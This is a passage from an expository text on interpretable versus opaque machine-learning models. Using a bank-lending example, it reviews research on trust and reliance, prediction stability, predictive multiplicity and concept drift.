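Some researchers try to keep the accuracy of a foundation model and still predict with a formula that people can read. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, do it by giving each new case its own linear rule. For the bank, their method would work like this:

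1. A foundation model predicts the outcome of every past loan without seeing that loan's own label.
2. The program fits one linear model to these predictions, for all borrowers.
3. When a new applicant arrives, the foundation model picks out the past borrowers it treats as most similar.
4. The program fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those borrowers, and adds the two together.

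The result is a single list of weights that produces that applicant's score, so the explanation is certain to match the prediction, which a post-hoc method can't guarantee. In 386 tests on classification data, the method was on average within 1.1 percentage points of TabICLv2, the foundation model that guides it, and it beat CatBoost in 266 (69%).

That loss of accuracy is small, but the method isn't a glass box in the sense used here. The weights show how each feature contributes to the score, but not why the applicant got those weights. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this. The foundation model still determines which past borrowers count as similar, and nobody can follow that step. Income may also carry a different weight for two applicants who earn the same amount. An applicant might be satisfied with a rule for their own case, but a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats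 income in general would have to read a new rule for every customer.

### Images and text

The results above are all for tabular data, where the features are already defined as columns. In images, nobody can write down by hand the features that distinguish a husky from a wolf in every pose and light, so a deep network has to learn them from examples.

An ordinary model can be hard to interpret when the data include images. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on a benchmark of 40 data sets, half with a column of images and half with a column of free text. Most models can't take images as input, so for them the benchmark passes each image through a pretrained network and compresses the output into 30 numbers, which become 30 ordinary columns. A logistic regression could use these columns, and anyone could look up its weights, but the columns don't stand for anything a person could name. The model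 would not be decomposable in Lipton's terms, because its inputs would come from a black box.

Short pieces of text are an easier case. Prior Labs also used a benchmark of 108 tables with entries such as names, addresses and job titles. For models that can't read text, the best way to turn it into columns was TF-IDF, an old method that scores a term higher the more often it appears in an entry and the rarer it is elsewhere. If the terms are whole words, a glass-box model can use these scores and stay readable, much as the models for Spambase use word frequencies. It may still lose a lot of accuracy. The strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the best model that was not a foundation model in 98% of their contests on this benchmark, although a win rate does not measure the size of the lead.

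A *concept bottleneck model* is meant to restore named columns to the data. For example, its training photographs of birds might be labelled with the species and with concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. A network predicts the concepts from the photograph, and a simple model then predicts the species from the concepts alone. The first step remains opaque, but a person can read the second and can correct a wrongly predicted concept, such as a brown wing labelled black.

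The model loses accuracy because its concepts leave out some of the information in the picture. If two species match on every concept in the list, the second step can't tell them apart, while an ordinary network can use any difference it finds in the picture. A longer list reduces the loss, but somebody has to choose the concepts and label thousands of photographs with them. This is feature engineering again, with much more work per feature than defining an age band. Designers can also let some unnamed information bypass the concepts. That tends to recover accuracy, but the predicted species then no longer depends only on concepts a person can check.

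Another approach makes the network easier to trace by forcing most of its weights to zero during training. Each unit then takes input from only a few others, so a researcher can follow a path through them. A network with fewer connections can express fewer patterns, so it will usually predict less accurately at a given size and has to be larger to make up the difference. A restriction like this might not reduce accuracy on a noisy table of loans, but the loss is easier to detect with photographs, which have much less noise.

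## Does opacity harm trust?

Studies of several thousand people have given little support to the usual argument that opacity harms trust, though they have tested only most of its steps. The argument is that users can't see an opaque model's reasons and people trust what they can check, so opacity lowers trust, and that is a loss. For example, a bank gains nothing from a model that ranks two more pairs in a hundred correctly if its loan officers ignore it. Gosiewska and colleagues put lack of trust first among the harms they attribute to opacity.

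### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is behaviour that an observer can measure, such as how often a loan officer follows the model's advice instead of overriding it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that the two can differ, since an officer may distrust a model but have to use it anyway. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the model, such as how often it is right and whether it treats applicants fairly. Trust is *warranted* when it depends on trustworthiness, so that people trust good models more than bad ones.

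If a bank hides the weights of its scorecard, the predictions don't change, so the scorecard is as reliable as before, but outsiders have a harder time finding out how reliable it is. Garouani and colleagues write that opacity makes black boxes "untrustworthy", which confuses trust, an attitude people have towards a model, with trustworthiness, a property of the model.

How often people follow a model is also a poor measure of how well they judge its advice. Suppose a model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 loan applications, and two officers each override it ten times. The first overrides ten of its mistakes and gets 90 decisions right. The second overrides ten correct recommendations and gets 70 right. Both followed the model 90% of the time, but only the first showed what Raees and Papangelis call *appropriate reliance*, the ability to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. Accepting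 wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

### Pricing apartments with a clear or a hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, with hypotheses registered in advance. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a linear model, and a fifth had no model. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether people could see its weights. The versions made the same predictions on nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour between the four groups had to come from the presentation.

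After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so it was more transparent to them. Yet they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They reported more confidence in the two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and apartment prices cut to a tenth.

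On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its answer.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. In both of the first two experiments, people who could see that weight corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

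For the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they knew there would be a model, and then revised their estimates. This made it possible to measure the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = | final estimate − first estimate | / | model's prediction − first estimate |

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes the guess to $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again had about the same influence, but this time people who saw a clear model were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who saw a hidden one.

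Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of weights distracts people from the apartment itself, and that making their own estimate first leads them to look at it properly. They tested the distraction idea on 800 more people. When participants saw no warning, those with the clear model again corrected its mistakes less than those with the opaque one. When a message in red pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared. The researchers suggest that designers flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and perhaps hide the weights until users ask for them.

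The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee to price apartments, and the "black box" was only a linear model with its weights hidden, so the experiments tested secrecy rather than complexity. Transparency did help the researchers, who knew which apartment the model would misprice because they had read its weights and seen how much bathrooms raised the predicted price. Even if a clerk with a minute per case can't do this, someone who studies a model before a bank adopts it can.

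### Whether readable models make their reasons visible

The argument assumes that users of a readable model see its reasons. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022) with 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. The education group used models that predict which Portuguese pupils will fail, and the real estate group used models that predict whether a house near Seattle will sell for at least $645,000. Everyone worked with one black box, with or without a SHAP explanation, and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. They tried to predict the model's output for a particular case and name its most important feature.

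Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and readable models on either task. People rated the readable models as more confusing. When shown a decision tree, many people picked the question at the top as the most important feature, whether or not it was.

However, every participant, including those given the black box, received a summary of how important each feature was overall. Participants given the readable models also received a diagram or a formula. The study is therefore decent evidence that extra detail can hinder understanding, but it doesn't show that people understand a black box without help. Some participants also misread the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the case in front of them.

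In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues asked 201 medical students to rate the quality of the explanation that each kind of model naturally provides. About half saw models that detect heart disease from 13 patient measurements, and the rest saw models that detect tumours in brain scans. The table gives median ratings on a seven-point scale.

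| Model | Heart disease | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 |
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 |
| Neural network | 2 | 2 |

The random forest ranks above linear regression here, the reverse of the usual order. This is probably because the students liked the look of a single tree, and were never shown all 100 trees in the forest or asked to follow them.

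In a second experiment, with 98 people, the neural network for brain scans got a median rating of 2 without an explanation and 6 when the researchers highlighted the part of the scan that had determined the prediction. These ratings need careful interpretation, because highlighting can look convincing but explain very little, as in Rudin's husky example. Herm and colleagues measured only how good the explanations seemed, not whether they helped anyone make better diagnoses.

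### Whether people trust what they can check

People tend to report slightly more trust in systems they find explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20, which they call moderate. Squaring that correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Even that may overstate its effect, because most of the studies used questionnaires, and a person who likes a system may well describe it as both clear and trustworthy.

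*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports an effect of similar size in an experiment on lay users. Varying what participants learned about a model's limitations explained 5.4% of the variation in their trust during the task. Participants' characteristics, including how readily they trust in general, explained a further 16.5%.

Transparency sometimes lowers trust. *Disciplining Deliberation* cites a 2019 study by Lu and colleagues in which people lost trust in an algorithm's predictions when they learned that the predictions came from a simple decision tree, perhaps because they had expected something more sophisticated.

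Trust can also rise while a model stays just as opaque. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model for *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. It predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

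The researchers divided 83 people into three groups and asked each person to judge eight candidates. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third got all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's features. The information was all true, but none of it revealed the rule.

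The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two. Its average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 in the first group, and it was also more likely to follow the model when the model was wrong. In the first group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the others. Nobody in any group worked out what the model was doing. The sample is small and Correll and colleagues designed the displays to mislead, but a vendor selling a poor model also has an incentive to design misleading displays.

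### Better joint decisions

Trust matters to the bank mainly because it affects the decisions that officers and models make together. Low trust does harm only when the model warrants more trust than it gets. If the model is better than the officers, too little trust reduces accuracy, as it did with the ordinary apartments. Less trust in the bar exam model, however, would have been an improvement.

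Explanations can make people rely more on a model, but they don't always. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that tell people what change would alter a prediction. Naming a single value ("with a debt of $8,000") didn't significantly increase reliance, but giving a range of values did. That effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features from the participants. In those cases, people followed the AI most of the time with or without an explanation, so opacity didn't deter them, perhaps because they had little other information.

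Relying more on a system does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the system more followed more of its advice, both good and bad. The two effects cancelled out, and trust had no significant link with the quality of joint decisions. People who scored higher on a test of which features mattered made better joint decisions. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply do better at both the test and the decisions. Still, it suggests that designers should focus more on improving users' measurable understanding than on making them feel confident.

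Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They found that an intervention such as an explanation improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about a loan officer who works with the same model for years.

Such an officer can learn where the model goes wrong, but an update can make that knowledge outdated. *Disciplining Deliberation* points out that an updated model may be more accurate overall but make new mistakes in cases where its users had rightly come to rely on it. The officer can then do worse with the new model than with the old one. The bank might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate update if its mistakes follow the pattern its officers already know.

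### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

If opacity only makes it harder to check whether a model deserves trust, there may be other ways to check. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they had good grounds for trusting it because they could see that it worked. By the same reasoning, a hospital that has tested a black box thoroughly doesn't need to understand it. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that accuracy and reliability matter more in health care than explanations do. *Disciplining Deliberation* reports that he also proposed other ways to achieve some of the goals of interpretability, such as making a model safer by ensuring that it is accurate across varied data sets.

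This is a strong argument, but it sets a higher standard than most models meet. A drug trial gives the drug to some patients but not others and compares their outcomes. A good AUC on held-out data shows only that a model predicts what happened under existing care. The pneumonia model would have passed that test with its asthma term intact, and could then have sent asthmatics home. An equivalent trial would let the model guide admissions for some patients and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. A hospital with a good result from such a trial would have good reason to trust a black box. Without one, reading the curves is among the few ways to find this kind of fault before it hurts someone.

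### Reasons that an applicant can contest

A patient mostly wants to get better, but an applicant whom a bank refuses may think the bank was wrong to refuse them. *Disciplining Deliberation* quotes Babic and colleagues, who make a similar distinction. They allow that accuracy may come first in diagnosis, but where an institution is allocating resources, they would accept a less accurate model as "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

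On this view, the bank owes the applicant reasons whether or not reasons increase trust, so the experiments above don't count against the view. A test showing that the model is usually right on thousands of past loans doesn't reveal whether the bank has mixed up this applicant's file with someone else's. To contest a refusal, the applicant needs to know which facts counted against them.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation both require organisations to disclose some information about their decisions, but neither bans black-box models. The US law entitles people whom a lender turns down to the specific reasons, and telling them that their score was too low is not enough. The EU law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, a phrase that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues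 cite as one motive for research on interpretable models.

A bank that uses a scorecard can easily comply with a requirement to explain refusals, by listing the features that lost the applicant the most points. If the list includes three late payments and the applicant made only two, they can send proof, and anyone can recalculate the score. A bank that uses boosted trees needs a post-hoc method to produce the list, which can misdescribe the model. An applicant might pay off the debt blamed in the refusal letter and be refused again, because the first refusal depended on the debt in combination with something else. The bank can avoid this problem by telling applicants only how much less debt would have led to approval, after verifying that it would.

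Even a verified statement of that kind covers just one way of changing one decision. It doesn't help an applicant who thinks the rule itself is unjust. Defendants have a similar problem with COMPAS, because they can't challenge its weights while its owner keeps them secret. An honest reason can help a great deal in such cases. Even the participants who saw all the charts and statistics for Correll and colleagues' bar exam model couldn't work out its rule, but a rejected candidate would have needed only to be told truthfully that the model predicted he would fail because he is a Black man.

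## Are opaque models less stable?

A refused applicant may also have been partly unlucky. The bank fitted its model to 10,000 loans, and a slightly different set, or a second training run on the same set, might have led to an approval. Gosiewska and colleagues list instability among the harms of opacity. Gosiewska and Biecek repeated the claim in 2020, but their benchmark measured only AUC and the number of parameters, not stability.

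### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean at least four things:

- *Stable predictions*: when the bank refits the model on a new sample of loans, each applicant gets about the same risk as before.
- *Stable structure*: the refitted model has about the same features, weights, bands or branches.
- *Smoothness*: two applicants who are nearly alike get nearly the same risk from the same model.
- *Stable explanations*: the bank gets the same reasons for the same prediction each time it asks for them.

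A model can be stable in one sense but not another. Suppose total debt and monthly repayments rise and fall together in the bank's records. One regression might put all the weight on debt, and a refit might put it all on repayments. Nearly every applicant would keep the same predicted risk, but the model's structure and the reasons in the refusal letters would change. A model can also be stable in all four senses and still be useless, for example if it predicts 4.8% for every applicant.

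Opaque models are usually said to be less stable because their estimates have higher variance. A flexible model estimates more quantities from the same loans, so each estimate uses fewer of them. In the earlier example of late payments, the model with 10 groups has 1,000 of the 10,000 loans in each group, and its averages are typically off by √(100/1,000) ≈ 0.3 days. The model with 500 groups has 20 loans in each, and its averages are typically off by √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 days. Refitting would therefore move its predictions about seven times as far.

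The arithmetic is right, but it concerns flexibility, which is not the same as opacity.

### Short models that change a lot

Suppose debt and income are almost equally good as the first question in a decision tree. Dropping a few hundred loans from the training data can change which one is better. Every later question then applies to a different group of borrowers, so the whole tree may change.

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a method unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the fitted models. His unstable methods include decision trees, neural networks and *subset selection*, which shortens a linear regression by keeping only a few features. Changing a single row can greatly alter the result of subset selection. *Ridge regression*, which keeps every feature and shrinks the weights, is stable. Both regression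 methods produce a readable weighted sum.

If the features are unrelated and on the same scale, the difference is easy to calculate. Let *b* be the weight from an ordinary regression and λ the strength of the simplification:

subset selection: keep *b* if it is at least λ in size, otherwise use 0

ridge regression: use *b* / (1 + λ)

Suppose a refit lowers the ordinary weight on years in the current job from 0.51 to 0.49. With λ = 0.5, subset selection changes the weight from 0.51 to 0, while ridge regression changes it from 0.34 to 0.33. In *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, Breiman (1995) proposed a compromise, the nonnegative garrote, which can also remove features but shrinks their weights gradually to zero. Here it changes the weight from 0.02 to 0. Breiman rated its stability between that of the other two methods. Dropping features to make a regression short enough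 to read can therefore also make it unstable.

### Steadier predictions from many trees

In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) described a technique he called *bagging*, which makes unstable methods more stable. A program draws 10,000 loans at random from the bank's 10,000, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and about 37% not at all. It grows a tree on this sample, repeats the process perhaps 50 times, and combines the trees' predictions by majority vote or by averaging. Random forests build on this technique.

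For a numeric outcome, the benefit follows from a simple identity:

average squared error of the trees = squared error of their average + variance among the trees

Suppose a payment arrives 5 days late and three trees predicted 2, 6 and 10 days. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 25, which average 11.7. The average prediction is 6 days, which has a squared error of 1. The difference of 10.7 is the variance of the three predictions, so averaging helps more when the predictions are more spread out.

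Bagging reduced the error of single trees by between 6% and 77% on 11 classification data sets. On an artificial data set where no model can have an error below 14%, single trees had an error of 29.1%. Bagging 10 trees reduced this to 21.8% and bagging 50 reduced it to 19.3%, but 100 trees did no better than 50. Bagging made no difference to nearest-neighbour models, which copy the label of the most similar past case, because they were already stable.

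Breiman acknowledged that bagging trees sacrifices "a simple and interpretable structure". In this case, making the model more stable also makes it more opaque, which is nearly the reverse of the original claim. But averaging doesn't always make a model opaque. An explainable boosting machine averages its curves over several samples and still has one curve per feature. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) argues for pursuing stability and interpretability together, since clinical practice needs reliable predictions and consistent explanations.

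### Retraining on patients' records

*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) proposes a test that works for any kind of model. The analyst repeats the entire model-building process on at least 200 samples drawn as in bagging, and records how far each patient's predicted risk differs from the original prediction. Riley and Collins applied the test to 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days, and to random subsets of these patients. Some of their regressions used the *LASSO*, which shrinks weights and sets some to zero.

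| Patients | Model | Average change in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40,830 | Logistic regression, 7 features | 0.3 points |
| 300 | Logistic regression, 7 features | 3 points |
| 752 | LASSO regression, 7 features | 1.9 points |
| 752 | LASSO regression, same 7 plus 20 meaningless features | 2.9 points |
| 752 | Random forest, trees at most 3 questions deep | 1.9 points |
| 752 | Random forest, no limit on depth | 4.7 points |

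Stability depends more on the amount of data than on the kind of model. With only 300 patients, ordinary regression could give someone with an original risk of 50% a new estimate anywhere from 10% to 80%. The LASSO, which often produces short and readable models, selected different meaningless features from one sample to the next and sometimes left out important ones.

The shallow forest was as stable as the LASSO regression on the same features, though its 100 trees are too many for anyone to follow. The deep forest was much less stable, so averaging many trees doesn't always make a model stable. But the test probably exaggerates the deep forest's instability, because it uses the same patients the original model was trained on. Deep trees partly memorise these patients' outcomes, and about 37% of the new samples leave out any given patient.

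In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) compared logistic regressions with neural networks of similar accuracy, training each model 100 times. The table shows how widely the predictions varied for simulated people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. Each range covers the middle 95% of one person's predictions, averaged over these people.

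| Model | Parameters | Range with 500 training cases | Range with 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 26 points | 8 points |
| Logistic regression with squares and products of features | 21 | 41 points | 13 points |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 281 | 39 points | 13 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 49 points | 15 points |

This supports the claim that networks are less stable than plain logistic regression. But the regression with squares and products varied about as much as the smaller network, even though anyone can inspect its 21 weights. Plain regression also had an advantage, because the outcomes came from a logistic formula.

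Networks also vary because training starts from random weights and takes the cases in random order, both of which depend on a number called the *random seed*. Logistic regression with a standard fitting method gives the same answer every time on the same data. With 500 cases, changing only the seed spread the predictions over 11 points for the smaller network and 14 for the larger one. This effect is little more than a quarter as large as that of new training data, though Miller and Blume call the two comparable. It would still be hard to defend to a patient whose treatment depended on the prediction. A hospital could reduce it by averaging several networks, which would sacrifice little interpretability because each network is already opaque.

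The networks also varied more on real heart attack records. Most of the variation was among patients whose risk was far above the 7% decision threshold, so many of them would have received the same decision each time.

Larger models can be more stable than smaller ones. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) trained each model 100 times and found that deep networks were more stable than a network with only two hidden units, which was the least stable of the linear and neural models. The small network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points because training sometimes settled on a poor solution.

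### Equally accurate models that disagree

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use *predictive multiplicity* for cases where almost equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same people. Their simplest example has the same pattern as the loans in two currencies. Suppose each of the four cells has 25 loans, and those with matching currencies are all repaid while the others all default. A linear model can get at most three cells right, and four linear models do this, each getting a different cell wrong. All four are readable and have an accuracy of 75%, but any two disagree on 50 of the 100 loans, and no applicant gets the same prediction from all four.

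The extra column for "the currencies differ" would end the disagreement, because perfect models can't contradict each other. The general rule is that two models can give conflicting yes–no predictions only if one of them is wrong:

share of conflicting predictions ≤ error of one model + error of the other

In the example, the limit is 25% + 25% = 50%, which is also the share of cases on which the models disagree. If a black box is more accurate than the readable alternatives, the limit on how often other good models can contradict it is lower. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the same point about medical diagnosis, where models disagreed mostly about cases they often got wrong.

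In ProPublica's COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the competing models one used. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for models that disagreed. Ordinary retraining might change far fewer predictions.

Neural networks can also disagree widely. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied random parts of training and found that models of similar accuracy could give conflicting predictions for up to about half of the cases. This doesn't show that networks are less stable than linear models, because the data and the ways of finding competing models differ between studies. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) examined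 logistic regression, decision trees, forests, boosting and neural networks, and found that refitting models on resampled data helped to identify people with conflicting predictions.

Even the choice between two readable models can change how a patient is classified. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five kinds of model to records of 6,087 people with suspected blood clots in the leg. Ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression and a neural network all had an AUC of 0.84. For one patient, the ordinary regression gave a risk of 1.1%, the network 1.2% and the ridge regression 2.8%. At the researchers' 2% threshold, only the ridge regression would have classified this patient as having a clot.

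The ridge regression put every patient above that threshold. The ordinary regression correctly cleared 31% of people without a clot and missed 2% of clots, while the network correctly cleared 75% of people without a clot but missed 18% of clots. A random forest gave another patient a risk of 3%, compared with 36% from the ordinary regression. Part of that difference is due to the forest's poor calibration, meaning that its predicted risks didn't match the observed rates well.

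Models can agree on every yes–no prediction and still disagree about the risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example in which two such models assign risks of 9.3% and 40.0% to the same case. A bank that set interest rates by risk might charge a borrower very different amounts depending on which model it used.

Test data may not show which of several good models is safest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Suppose every past borrower with a guarantor also had a small loan. One model might link their low default rate to the guarantor and another to the size of the loan. Both would fit the records equally well but give different predictions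 for the first applicant with a guarantor and a large loan.

D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in deep networks for images, language and medical records, where changing only the random seed altered how a model behaved in stress tests. They also found it in simple models, including one from medical genomics. A readable model has an advantage here because a loan officer, for example, can see which feature the model relies on and object if that choice makes no sense.

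### The order of the columns

The bank doesn't train a tabular foundation model on its loans, so it has no training seed to vary, but the arbitrary order of the columns can still affect the predictions. Biloš and colleagues found that reordering the columns could change accuracy by up to eight percentage points. A standard logistic regression gives the same predictions whatever the column order. Makers of foundation models reduce the problem by averaging predictions over several column orders.

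An opaque model can avoid this fault. Mitra, another tabular foundation model, treats the columns as an unordered set, and reordering them changed its predicted probabilities by at most 0.3% on average. Biloš and colleagues also made small edits to TabPFN and TabICLv2 that removed some of the order effects without reducing accuracy.

Replacing every number with its rank in the column did more damage, lowering TabPFN's accuracy by 8 points and TabICLv2's by 10, but Mitra's by only 0.4. All three models are about equally opaque, so opacity can't explain the difference.

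### Reasons that change

A post-hoc explanation can vary even when the model stays the same. LIME, for example, fits its linear model to random variations of an applicant's record, so a second run can produce different weights. Using more variations reduces this effect, but it doesn't help if the bank retrains the black box and the new one works differently. Miller and Blume warn that feature importances may then reflect "an arbitrary draw" from the possible models.

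Explanations can also change with the method used to produce them. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a boosted model to predict one column of random numbers from 20 others. SHAP showed that the model relied on these features. *Permutation importance*, which measures how much the error rises when a feature's values are shuffled, showed that all of them were irrelevant on test data. Both results were correct, because the model used the features but they didn't help it predict. A bank that switched from one method to the other could report different reasons without changing its model.

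A scorecard avoids this problem because its points come directly from the calculation. The applicant gets the same breakdown every time until the bank refits the scorecard and the weight moves from debt to repayments.

### Jumps at the edges of bands

A scorecard with hand-made bands can give nearly identical applicants very different scores. In the bank's age model, a borrower's predicted probability of default drops from 8% to 3% on their thirtieth birthday, so the odds fall from 0.087 to 0.031, a factor of about 2.8. At 60, the odds rise by a factor of 2.4.

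Refitting wouldn't remove the jump at 30. The standard error of the difference in log-odds is

√(1/160 + 1/1,840 + 1/180 + 1/5,820) ≈ 0.11

using the numbers of defaults and repaid loans in the two bands. If the true factor is 2.8, new samples of this size would usually give one between 2.3 and 3.5. The model has fairly stable predictions and a stable structure, but it isn't smooth.

If a program chooses the bands, their edges can move too. Moving an edge from 30 to 28 would lower a 29-year-old's predicted risk from about 8% to about 3%, although nothing about the borrower had changed. SAFE uses a black box to set the edges of the glass box's bands, so changes in the black box can move those edges.

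The predictions of boosted trees and forests also change in jumps, but combining many trees often replaces one large jump with several smaller ones. A logistic regression on raw age has no jumps, but it was barely better than guessing on this table.

### Seeing instability

The claim that opaque models are less stable holds best for flexible neural networks trained on small tabular datasets. Miller and Blume sensibly advise making the stability of individual predictions a main criterion when models are about equally accurate. But that criterion can favour the less interpretable model, such as a shallow forest over a single tree, or a ridge regression over a regression with fewer variables.

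Readable models make unstable structure easier to notice. An analyst can refit a scorecard on several samples, compare the versions, and see whether debt and repayments have swapped places or the boundary of an age band has moved. Checking whether predictions are stable doesn't require a readable model, because Riley and Collins' test compares only the outputs. Either way, the analyst has to fix any instability by collecting data on more loans, restricting the model or averaging several versions of it.

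## Are opaque models more easily broken by concept drift?

Collecting data on more loans or averaging several models makes predictions steadier only as long as borrowers keep behaving as they did. When interest rates rise or a large employer closes, a model fitted to old loans still predicts from patterns in those loans. Gosiewska and colleagues list sensitivity to concept drift among the effects of opacity.

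### Three kinds of change

Let x stand for an applicant's features and y for the outcome. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, distinguish three changes:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the mix of applicants.
- *Label shift* is a change in P(y), the overall rate of default.
- *Concept shift*, or concept drift, is a change in P(y given x), the default rate among applicants with the same features.

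The three are linked:

P(y) = sum over all kinds of applicant of P(x) × P(y given x)

The bank's default rate can therefore rise because it attracts riskier people or because the same people have become riskier. Suppose the bank advertises to students, and the share of borrowers under 30 doubles to 40%. The overall default rate rises from 4.8% to 5.6%, but a model with the right rate for each age group remains correct because those rates haven't changed.

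In label shift in the strict sense, defaults become more or less common, but the mix of features among defaulters stays the same, as does the mix among people who repay. Everyone's odds of default are multiplied by the same factor. This also changes P(y given x), but adding one constant to the log-odds corrects any model, interpretable or not. Concept drift in general can't be fixed this easily because it can affect one group and not the rest. Gardner and colleagues think almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of covariate shift, label shift and concept drift.

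### A change among young borrowers

Suppose the default rate among under-30s rises from 8% to 14% and nothing else changes. In the next 10,000 loans, 280 of the 2,000 young borrowers default instead of 160. The scorecard with age bands and a boosted model fitted to the same earlier loans both still predict 8% for this group on average, because their predictions depend only on the features, whose distribution hasn't changed.

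The AUC does not reveal the drift. For the age-band model it rises from 0.62 to 0.68, because young borrowers were already at the top of the risk ranking and now account for more of the defaults. But the model is now miscalibrated. It underestimates young borrowers' risk, so a bank that sets interest rates by risk would charge them far too little. The bank can detect this by comparing predicted and actual defaults in each age group. About 200 completed loans to under-30s would usually be enough, since the model predicts 16 defaults among them, give or take four, and the new rate produces about 28.

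Repairing the scorecard takes one number:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = −3.476 + 1.661 × (under 30) + 0.889 × (60 or over)

The weight on "under 30" was 1.034, and the other two numbers do not change. The boosted model has no single weight for being under 30, because age appears in thousands of leaves alongside other features. But the bank can add the same difference, 0.627, to the log-odds of every applicant under 30 without inspecting or changing the trees. This raises their average predicted risk to roughly 14%.

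The bank could also refit either model. If it adds the 10,000 new loans to the old ones, both models will learn a rate of 11% for the young, halfway between the old true rate and the new one. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) trains each year's models on all earlier years, which makes good use of scarce data but has this drawback.

In this example, the drift damages both models equally. Some people expect black boxes to do worse because complex models learn fine patterns that soon fade, and because a change inside a black box is harder to diagnose and repair.

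### Whether fine patterns fade first

The classic argument that complex models may lose their advantage under concept drift comes from Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). Fitting a model captures the broad patterns first and the small ones later. On ten data sets, a simple linear rule achieved 85% to 100% of the best known method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. The complex method's lead comes from the small patterns, which Hand expects to be the least likely to survive a change in the population. A random test set hides this problem because its cases come from the same period as the training data.

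Hand's evidence comes from 92,258 personal loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear rule and a decision tree to every other customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to later customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree started with the lower cost of errors, but its lead began to shrink around the 40,000th customer.

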